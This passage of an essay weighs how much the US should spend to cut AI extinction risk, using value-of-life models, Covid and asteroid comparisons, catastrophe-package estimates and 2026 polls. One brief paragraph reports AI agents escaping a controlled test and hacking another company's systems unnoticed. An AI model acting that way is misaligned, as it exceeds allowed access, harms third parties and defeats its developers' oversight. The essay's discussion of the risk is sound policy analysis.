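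These inputs are guesses, so Jones varies them. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best share falls to 5.9% of GDP. If spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the share falls to 7.2%, because each dollar buys less safety. If it would remove 80%, the share also falls, to 12.5%, because less spending is needed to get most of the benefit.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mainly when the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. According to Gilson (2026), 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones thinks the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now."

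The 65% is a share of the combinations Jones chose to try, not the probability that spending 1% of GDP is worthwhile. He gave every level of risk from 0% to 2% the same chance, and did the same for effectiveness, so different ranges could produce a different share.

The annual figures are also hard to reconcile with the $100,000 Jones started from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, and in his model it cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per statistical life, that cut is worth about $33,000. The mismatch seems to arise because Jones lets ten years of spending reduce the risk, but measures the value of life in single years of consumption and subtracts the cost as if people paid it for only one year. If we count all ten years, even the first 1% of GDP costs more than it is worth in his main case. It costs $8,500 per person and cuts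 the risk by about 0.033 percentage points, which is worth $3,300.

Spending 1% of GDP could still be justified if safety work is more effective than Jones assumes. The work would have to cut the risk by 0.085 percentage points over the decade, or about a twelfth of the original 1% risk. Hoping for a cut that large isn't outlandish, but whether safety work can achieve it is a question about technology and institutions, so evidence about what people want can't support the claim.

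Spending might even increase the risk, a possibility Jones's formula leaves out. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) points out that people who work on AI risk often accuse each other of making it worse, and fears that spending $100 billion a year could backfire.

The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, says that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right about the method, safety would mainly require giving up AI's benefits, which might include longer lives, rather than spending money on research. In a 2024 paper, Jones found that if AI reduces mortality, people could be justified in accepting fairly large risks of extinction to get it. The same wish to stay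 alive could therefore support either a large safety budget or faster development. Stanford GSB's *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise* (2024) reports his warning that those results were neither predictive nor prescriptive.

### Covid, asteroids and the price of survival

Jones compares AI with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. By that standard, he suggests, similar spending to reduce the risk from AI could be worthwhile, since many experts think that risk is at least as large.

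But this comparison implies a much lower value of life than $10 million. Four per cent of $85,000 is $3,400 per person. If that sacrifice had removed the whole risk, the implied value of a statistical life would be

$3,400 ÷ 0.003 ≈ $1.1 million.

At that value, removing a 1% risk from AI is worth about $11,000 per person, not $100,000.

Covid killed about 1.3 million Americans despite the sacrifice, so the price paid per life saved depends on how many more would have died if nobody had changed their behaviour. If Americans paid $10 million per life, their sacrifice cut the average risk of death by only 0.034 percentage points, which is about 110,000 deaths in a country of 330 million. If it prevented more deaths, they paid less for each.

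Evidence from wages and evidence from the pandemic can disagree even if both are accurate. Workers who take dangerous jobs know roughly what the extra pay is and can turn it down. The 4% of GDP spent on Covid was the sum of millions of separate decisions and some government orders, a total nobody chose, and people made those decisions without knowing how much safety they were getting. Staying at home also protected neighbours, so people may have done less of it than everyone would have wanted. Covid also mostly killed old people, who had fewer years to lose than the typical worker.

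Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. In 2020, he and two colleagues used a value-of-life calculation to estimate that Americans would give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%. So the way regulators value life supports a sacrifice several times larger than the one people made.

Spending on asteroid defence points to an even lower value per life. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, chose asteroids because, unlike Covid, they could kill everybody. She estimates that US asteroid defence cost about $3 billion and cut the chance of a collision that wipes out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That saves 4,080 lives in expectation, at about $750,000 each. She counts a "city-killer" asteroid that hits the United States as if it would kill everyone there, which overstates the spending's effectiveness. Excluding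 those asteroids raises the cost per life to about $1.2 million, still far below $10 million.

An analyst could use any of these values to set a budget for removing a 1% risk from AI:

| Source of the value | Value of a statistical life | Worth of removing a 1% risk | Share of GDP a year for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US regulators | $10 million | $100,000 | 5.9% |
| Covid, if the sacrifice removed the whole risk | $1.1 million | $11,000 | 0.7% |
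| Asteroid defence (Chevalier) | $0.75 million | $7,500 | 0.4% |

Chevalier suggests two explanations for the low spending on asteroid defence. People may think that extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Or they may care a great deal but be unable to judge such small probabilities, so they put little pressure on politicians. A 2023 Pew Research Center survey supports the second explanation. Only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't undertake asteroid defence, and 60% thought it should be the agency's highest priority. A government's budget can therefore be poor evidence of what its citizens want, although survey respondents give up nothing by calling something a priority.

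An analyst who wants only to record preferences has no neutral way to choose a row of the table. She might prefer the wage evidence because workers understand their choices better, or the asteroid evidence because the danger is more like AI.

### A cheaper package

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start with a list of measures and ask whether they are worth their cost. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the probabilities they rely mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is

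1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

Spread evenly over time, that risk is about 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Their measures include research on making AI systems do what people intend, prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that would monitor wastewater for new pathogens, and stronger nuclear agreements. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans is then

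0.1% × 5/9 ≈ 0.055% per person

0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion.

The $7 million is the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation used in 2021. Shulman and Thornley also assume that the government pays all the costs immediately and gets all the benefits ten years later, and they discount the benefits at 7% a year. The discounted benefits are still worth $646 billion, so the package passes the cost-benefit test. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their $517 billion share alone exceeds the cost.

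Most of these assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think the package would actually cut the risk by 0.5 points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per statistical life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The 0.1-point reduction in risk is still the least certain input. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that differ in whatever we are unsure about, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. With their other cautious assumptions, the package would break even at about 1 in 1,600. That threshold is easy to meet if the measures work at all, but we can't use a record of past catastrophes to check whether they do.

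They are also far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can reduce the risk. In his main case, spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade, about $3.1 trillion in total, cuts the risk by 0.033 points. They expect three times that cut for an eighth of the money. The comparison is rough, because their package covers three dangers and the catastrophes they consider could leave billions of people alive. But it suggests that the size of a sensible budget depends at least as much on how well safety measures work as on how much people value their lives.

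We can also infer little about an AI budget from the package. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, out of itemised costs of about $320 billion. Nearly all the rest is for pandemic measures, which can be justified separately. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. Nobody can make a similar argument for AI from the frequency of past AI catastrophes. The $646 billion therefore doesn't show that the AI part of the package is worth its cost, although spending $10 billion on AI would need to save only a few thousand lives in expectation to be worthwhile.

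If an analyst used Chevalier's $750,000 per life instead of $7 million, the package would be worth only $136 billion before discounting and would fail. At the same $750,000 per life, but with the more optimistic cut of 0.5 points and a 3% discount rate, it would be worth about $506 billion and would pass.

### Whose probabilities?

In both calculations, the public supplies only the value of a life, and experts supply the probabilities. A person who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk hasn't agreed that AI has a 1% chance of killing her. The budget depends heavily on those probabilities. When Jones halves the risk in his main case, the best share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8% to 8.3%, and at a risk of 0.1% it falls to zero.

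Experts disagree widely about the risk, and their answers may also depend on how the question is worded. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, lists framing and overconfidence among the biases that could affect such estimates. Shulman and Thornley note that machine-learning researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the wording changed slightly. So the preference and the probability that an analyst multiplies together may both have been constructed in response to survey questions.

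Lashkari also points out that people may treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. Suppose experts' estimates of the risk from AI run from 0.1% to 5%. One person might plan for a figure near the middle. Another might plan for 5%, because they want the policy that does best if the worst plausible estimate is true. An analyst can't tell from wages which of them is more typical, because miners and roofers face dangers with known accident rates.

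### From small risks to everybody's death

Most evidence for the value of a statistical life concerns risks of about 1 in 10,000 or less. A 1% risk is 100 times larger, and Jones's $100,000 is 100 times the $1,000 for a risk of 1 in 10,000. But someone paying for 100 equal reductions in risk would get poorer with each payment and want to keep more of what she had left. The $100,000 figure doesn't account for this, although Jones's model does, by making each dollar more valuable as consumption falls.

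Shulman and Thornley have a stronger case here. Their package cuts each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800 and costs roughly $1,200 per person over ten years. That reduction is still larger than those in most wage studies, but most households could afford the payment.

The budget could also be too low, because Jones asks what people would pay to remove a risk. If AI companies are creating the risk, an analyst could instead ask how much compensation people would demand to accept it, and many would want more than $100,000 for a 1% chance of death.

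A catastrophe also kills many people at once. Suppose each of a town's 10,000 residents has a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. A standard cost-benefit analysis gives the same value to removing that risk whether the residents face separate dangers or all live below a single dam that might burst.

Residents might reasonably pay more to make the dam safe. A roofer may accept danger money partly because his family could live on it if he fell, but the money is no use to a family that would die with him. The flood would also destroy things that survive an ordinary death, such as the town's school and the memory of the people who lived there. Shulman and Thornley add that dying in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic is probably worse than dying in a car crash. The EPA has recommended a higher value for cancer risks on similar grounds.

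Someone could also value the dam less, because each resident dies only once either way and a sudden flood that kills everyone leaves nobody to grieve. This seems a strange reason to neglect a dam, but an analyst can't use wage data to rule it out, because workers who accept a dangerous job aren't deciding whether everybody else dies too.

### Several catastrophes at once

A government that pays to prevent one catastrophe has less money to prevent others. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that if the costs of prevention are large, a government that evaluates each catastrophe separately can prevent too many of them.

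In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. If only one existed, society would give up 33% of its consumption, now and later, to prevent it. With the other still coming, it would give up 40% to prevent the first, because people who expect to be poor have more reason to protect what they will have left. But it would give up only 60% to prevent both, which is less than the 80% it would take to spend 40% on each.

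Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35%. Taken separately, each is worth preventing, since 40% is more than 35%. But once society has prevented one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of what remains. Martin and Pindyck calculate that welfare is −5 if society does nothing, −4.62 if it prevents one catastrophe and −4.73 if it prevents both. (Only the order of these numbers matters.) So society should prevent only one.

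Dealing with the most serious danger first and then reconsidering doesn't always work either. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes in which preventing the first has by far the greatest benefit relative to its cost, yet society does best by preventing only the second and third.

This is a serious problem for a budget as large as Jones's. If reducing AI risk warrants 15.8% of GDP, and similar calculations give the same share to each of four other dangers, the total is 79% of GDP. The problem hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's package, which costs about $40 billion a year, or 0.13% of US GDP. At that scale, paying for one measure doesn't make people noticeably less willing to pay for another.

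The catastrophes in Martin and Pindyck's example destroy income, but dangers that kill people can interact in the opposite way. If a woman has a 20% chance of dying in a nuclear war whatever happens with AI, removing the risk from AI is worth less to her, because she may not live to benefit. Jones acknowledges this effect but expects it to be small if the other risks are small.

### People who cannot pay

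Future people cannot pay for anything today, so an analyst can count them only if living people care about them or if she decides to include them herself. In one version of his model, Jones includes one future generation as large as the present population and values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a typical American. This triples the value of survival and raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. He calls this limited altruism, and one generation is indeed small compared with the number of people who might one day live. But Jones chose the number of generations himself, as Stern chose a discount rate for the climate.

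Foreigners can pay, but Shulman and Thornley's main calculation leaves them out too. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people saves 5 million lives in expectation, and fewer than 4% of those lives (181,500) are American. Shulman and Thornley think there is a moral case for counting the rest, and note that the Biden administration counted harm to foreigners when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions. Countries could also share the bill, although Chevalier warns that some would rather let others pay. Other countries could benefit from asteroid defence without contributing to it, and hardly any of them contributed.

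Shulman and Thornley propose to account for future people through altruistic willingness to pay, the amount citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. They take the idea from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, and US agencies have used it. When the Justice Department assessed a rule on access to buildings, it argued that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay only pennies each to help those who do.

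The money people would pay for the sake of humanity's future would mainly fund things that do little for people alive today. One example is a refuge, a well-equipped shelter where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save too few living people to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

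### Persuade first, measure afterwards

Shulman and Thornley address their advice to longtermists, people who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. Many longtermists think that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because so many people would never live. Shulman and Thornley point out that a government acting on this view would demand enormous sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in the risk. It might cut medical care and pensions to pay scientists high salaries to stay away from dangerous research, or to build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. No democratic government could keep such a policy going for long.

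They want longtermists to argue for their view in public instead, and so raise what citizens are willing to pay. The government should then fund whatever passes a cost-benefit test that includes this altruistic willingness to pay. Longtermists shouldn't press it to fund more, even in private or after it has funded everything that passes. One reason is respect for what their fellow citizens want. Another is that people who suspect longtermists of planning to sacrifice the present generation will keep them out of power, and both present and future people will be worse off.

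Shulman and Thornley also think longtermists would give up little by accepting this rule, because the first measures achieve most of the reduction in risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape leads to an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and cut the total by 0.5 percentage points. Early detection would halve the second, but once laboratories are safer, it would cut the total by only another 0.25 points. This pattern is plausible for pathogens, where several defences can work in sequence. It is less clear for AI, where cheap safety research might achieve little until someone pays for something much more expensive.

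The proposal partly combines the two stances. Longtermists tell people what they ought to care about, citizens can reject the advice, and analysts later record what citizens have decided. This answers the objection that an expert with no mandate is steering public decisions, because an expert's values enter the budget only if citizens adopt them first.

It also moves the advice to an earlier stage, where it is harder to detect from the final figure. Suppose citizens would pay $1 a year for refuges before a publicity campaign and $5 afterwards. An analyst who reports only the $5 records a preference accurately but omits that the campaign made the budget five times as large. Shulman and Thornley are encouraged by the survey in which more people called extinction uniquely bad after reading a reminder about the long-term future, but somebody has to choose what such a reminder mentions. The analyst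 could at least report both amounts and describe the arguments people heard, including any from opponents who wanted the money spent on hospitals.

Measuring moral commitments in dollars also gives richer people more weight again. If one billionaire would pay $500 million a year for refuges and nobody else would pay anything, the average would still be about $1.50 per American, and a strict cost-benefit test would support spending the full $500 million. Voting doesn't have this problem, and citizens who have been persuaded that future people matter can vote for a larger budget without naming a price.

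This makes the limit on lobbying look stricter than it needs to be. Campaigners against slavery didn't promise to ask legislators only for what the public would pay to end it. Citizens who think the government owes future people more than the measured amount can ordinarily say so to elected representatives, who can refuse. Shulman and Thornley's worry about trust is a better reason for restraint where longtermists hold office or advise in private, since the public can't easily see what they are asking for.

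Anyone who accepts the rule has to accept it even when the amount is disappointing. Americans might hear the best arguments about AI and still be willing to pay no more per life than their government spends on asteroid defence. Longtermists could keep trying to change their minds, but they would have promised not to ask the government for more.

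## Can the public evaluate the risks of powerful AI systems yet?

An analyst who asks citizens what they would pay to protect humanity from AI assumes that they have some idea what they would be buying. The water filter was fairly easy in this respect, because a resident needed to understand only one number and the analyst could explain it. To evaluate the risk from a powerful AI system, she would have to:

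1. find out what the system can do;
2. judge how likely it is to cause serious harm;
3. grasp what the possible outcomes would be like;
4. weigh those outcomes against each other and against the benefits of AI.

Experts can help her only with the tasks they do better than she does, and with AI there are fewer of those than usual.

### What laypeople and experts don't know

Most people know little about how AI works, and using it doesn't seem to teach them much. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% of 5,154 American adults surveyed online in July 2026 said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents also judged whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, and got an average of 48% right. Among people who use AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, but daily users averaged only 49%.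 Guessing would get about 50% right, although that comparison is unfair if respondents could say they weren't sure.

AI developers know far more than the public, but their own systems can still surprise them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, neither company knew about it at first. A member of the public could hardly have known what the agents would do if the people testing them didn't.

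Experts also disagree widely about the chance of disaster. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, at least ten times the risk in Jones's main case. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) cites earlier estimates ranging from 2%, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, to more than 90%, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

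Surveying more experts makes an estimate more stable but not necessarily more accurate. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, half of whom gave a probability of at least 5% that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He doubts that most respondents did a careful risk analysis. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replies that it is still important to know whether most researchers think the danger is real. The survey is decent evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they had no past cases on which to base the 5% figure, whereas an engineer estimating whether a waste site will leak can count the containers that have leaked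 before.

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts about 18 possible harms. The voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than the experts did. Both groups thought existential catastrophes would be worse than economic or ethical harms but were less likely. The researchers couldn't tell whether the voters were too alarmed or the experts too complacent. The experts may not have been typical of their field, because the researchers emailed 8,000 to recruit these 120.

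So an analyst can't correct the public's estimates of AI risk the way she could correct the resident who thought a waste site had a 1-in-10 chance of leaking. She can tell people that a particular argument is wrong, or that a system has failed a particular test. But if somebody puts the chance of extinction at 15%, she can only tell him that some experts would put it much lower and others much higher.

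Nobody has experienced the worst outcomes of powerful AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, who can picture self-driving trucks on Interstate 35 all day and night, loading and unloading without him. When he talks about AI escaping human control, he brings up the film *Terminator* and says he doesn't know where it's going to land. An AI researcher could give him more detailed scenarios but would also have to imagine them.

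The researchers' survey also combined two very different outcomes in one question. In one, everyone is dead, while in the other people might live comfortably for centuries without ever again deciding anything important. Someone could reasonably accept a higher risk of one than of the other, so even a perfect estimate of their combined probability wouldn't be enough for her to decide what to do.

The remaining task is to weigh the possible outcomes, and experts have no special authority over that. People can't weigh outcomes well if they know little about them or how likely they are, but some judgements require much less knowledge than others. Someone who can't explain how a chatbot works may still have a good view on whether a company should certify the safety of its own products.

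### How many Americans fear extinction?

In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Quinnipiac University Poll then surveyed Americans, and the headline of its report, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Roser (2026), in the Our World in Data article *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, quotes the question: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?"

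Other pollsters asked about the size of the risk. The research firm Public First ran a poll for Politico (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos included extinction in a list of possible harms from the growth of AI (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). A few months earlier, the magazine The Argument had asked voters whether extinction was likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

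| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether extinction from AI is likely | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First, in The Blaze | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | US adults | Concern about a threat to human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
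| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | Whether the risk of extinction is high | 33% high |

A journalist could use this table to report that 27%, 33%, 63% or 73% of Americans fear that AI will end humanity. Much of the difference depends on which answers the pollster adds together. If we count only the strongest answers, the three autumn polls look much more alike: 38% were very concerned, 37% thought the risk was significant or destruction almost certain, and 33% called the risk high. These answers aren't equivalent, so the match may be partly luck, but "somewhere over a third are seriously worried" is probably a fairer summary than any of the four figures above.

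Worry is also different from an estimated probability, because someone can be very concerned about a 1% chance of everybody dying. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. It estimated that the average answer for the whole population would be 26%, the median 15% and the most common answer about 1%. In its earlier survey, where people chose from a scale of words, an estimated 66% of the public thought extinction "not at all likely".

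An analyst who wanted to multiply the public's own probability by the 330 million people in the United States would get very different totals:

1% × 330 million = 3.3 million expected deaths

15% × 330 million = 49.5 million

26% × 330 million = 85.8 million.

If she relied on the scale of words, she might not do the calculation at all. Rethink Priorities warns that people who answer in percentages may not understand what the percentages imply.

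Even people who say extinction is likely often don't treat it as urgent. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought it likely, but more than nine in ten of them (25% of all voters) did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. Only 6% of all voters did. Some of those who left AI out may have answered "likely" without thinking much about it. Others may feel, as Theusch does, that they can do nothing to control AI. A government that used the 6% to set its priorities would mistake that helplessness for a lack of interest.

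### Safety first, and ahead of China

Two polls from the same week in September seem to contradict each other. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% said it was more important for the United States to ensure safe and responsible AI development than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. But in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans said the country must develop AI faster than China.

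If both polls are accurate, at least 23% of Americans hold both views, since more than 50% and 73% add up to more than 123%. The views are compatible, just as a parent can think a child's health matters more than her exam results and still want her to do well. Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between two aims, so anyone who cared about both had to say which came first. People can agree that the country needs to beat China without saying what they would give up for it.

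Results from polls that asked about each aim separately fit this explanation. In an Associated Press-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times in October, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI development, and 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat, and 22% not too or not at all. An advocate of faster development could report that 77% of Americans think leadership is important, and an opponent could report that most don't think it is very important.

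People's views about the race also depend on who they think is ahead. Of Pew's respondents, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. Someone who believes the United States is well ahead may want it to develop AI faster than China and still support slowing down. Someone who wants the same thing but believes China is ahead would have to want American companies to speed up, or China to slow down too. An analyst who recorded only that both want to beat China would miss that they might support opposite policies.

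Poll questions test the public's priorities more clearly when they mention the downside of caution. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the Politico poll, majorities in several of the six countries Public First surveyed would accept their own country falling behind if this made AI development more responsible and safer. However, respondents could have taken "falling behind" to mean anything from a slightly worse chatbot to a weaker army.

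The poll results are more consistent on the pace of AI development. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% bad. When Public First asked Americans to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks and continuing it for further benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue.

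Support for stopping depends much more on the options offered. Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of development, and 47% chose to slow down, while 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, which is a much bigger commitment than stopping until safety tests exist. Someone who would like a slowdown may choose a pause if the only alternative is to carry on, so the 48% in the Politico poll probably includes many people who would have chosen to slow down if given Quinnipiac's options.

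### How much risk would people accept?

To set a limit, an official would need to know the highest chance of catastrophe that people would accept in return for the benefits of AI, and none of these questions measures that. Every poll described so far would record the same opinion for two people who are very concerned, put the chance of extinction at 10%, and want development to slow down. Yet if companies could cut the chance to 1%, one of them might be happy to go ahead for the sake of new medicines, while the other might refuse at one in a million.

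An analyst could learn something about this number by combining two of the questions. Let p be the chance of catastrophe that a person believes she faces, and a the highest chance she would accept. If she thinks a pause would remove the danger, and weighs only the danger against the benefits, she should support the pause when

p > a.

If a respondent puts the risk at 15% and supports a pause, the analyst learns that the highest risk she would accept is below 15%, but it could be 14% or one in a billion. If her neighbour puts the risk at 1% and wants development to continue, his limit is at least 1%. With enough people giving different estimates, the analyst could narrow the range of limits if the percentages were meaningful, but the gap between Rethink Priorities' two surveys is a good reason to doubt that they are.

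The Politico poll also shows why the assumption about pauses matters. In the poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% supported a pause. So at least 15% of Americans saw such a risk and didn't choose a pause. They may have accepted the risk or expected other countries to carry on developing AI. Some were presumably among the 22% who didn't know.

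Campaign groups have come closest to asking about a limit, but their wording tends to leave the number unclear. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults from the autumn of 2025. Just under two-thirds supported a pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. A respondent could take "safe" to mean no risk at all, in which case the pause would never end, or about as safe as flying. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. This is unsurprising, since a guarantee is appealing when nobody mentions its drawbacks or whether engineers can provide one.

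Quinnipiac did mention a drawback when it asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 86% said yes. But 53% of its respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and many of them may see slower development as another benefit. Their support for standards is sincere, but it doesn't show how much they would give up for safety.

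A better survey would describe a definite benefit, such as getting a treatment for a common cancer ten years earlier, and ask whether people would accept it with a given chance of human extinction. One group would be told 1%, another 0.1% and a third 0.001%. This survey might still fail, because the three groups might give nearly the same answer, just as people gave nearly the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. The limit the pollster found would then look precise but mostly reflect which probability she had chosen to mention.

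### Would information change their minds?

The warnings of September 2026 were a rough test of how people respond to new information. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. Yet opinions about AI's overall effect had hardly changed. In March, Quinnipiac had found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. By the end of September, the figures were 53% and 34%. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which is within the margin of error.

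Something similar happened in 2023, after prominent researchers and executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Rethink Priorities measured Americans' worry about AI that April and again in June, a few days after the statement. It estimated that a randomly chosen American in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one chosen in April, where 50% would mean no change.

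Information may still make a difference. Many people had already heard the warnings, since Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) found that most thought AI could threaten civilisation. Quinnipiac's question was about daily life, so it could also have missed a change in fears about survival. Opinions clearly do change over longer periods. Roser notes that Pew's respondents who felt more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who felt more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less positive after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

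Researchers would need to give information to a random half of their respondents, then question both halves immediately and again some months later, to find out how it affects their answers. Testing each of the four tasks separately would also help. Someone who wants stricter rules after learning what AI agents did in a test has changed a belief about what systems can do, and might change it back if the next generation behaved better. Better test results might not affect her much if she wants stricter rules because a discussion made her think about her grandchildren, since what changed then was how she weighs the outcomes.

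The same applies to citizens' forums, although organisers would find it unusually hard to write a fair briefing about AI. For nuclear waste, they could give participants the engineers' estimate and its range, but for AI they would have to include both Hubinger's 10% and Dietterich's doubts about whether such numbers mean anything. Leaving out either would push participants towards one side. If participants still disagreed after hearing both, that wouldn't show that the forum had failed, because the experts disagree too.

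Conversations with chatbots can shift people's political opinions, and presumably their opinions about AI too. This could be useful when it helps someone understand good evidence. But people increasingly ask chatbots about the news, and the companies that make chatbots have a large financial interest in what the public thinks of AI.

Having two teams with opposing sympathies run separate forums is a weaker safeguard if both groups of participants spend their evenings asking the same chatbot about AI, since the chatbot might be why they agree. The organisers could ask participants to keep a record of these conversations. They could also give some groups a chatbot and others only human experts, and see whether their conclusions differ.

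### Which judgements can analysts use now?

An analyst can rely more on a public judgement if it stays the same when the question is reworded, lasts more than a few weeks, and doesn't depend on knowledge that most people lack.

The general dislike of AI passes the first test easily. Roser compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. When pollsters offered a middle answer, many people chose it, including 37% in Pew's survey. That lowered the share of positive answers to 9%, but negative answers still outnumbered them. Roser excluded opt-in online polls because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found only 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. The CBS results come from YouGov's volunteer panel, so they deserve a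 little more caution than those from Quinnipiac or ABC.

Still, knowing that people dislike AI doesn't help an official much, because many of them use it anyway. Quinnipiac's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured. An analyst who studied only their behaviour could conclude that they increasingly approved of it. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. A student can use a chatbot for her homework and wish that nobody had one without contradicting herself.

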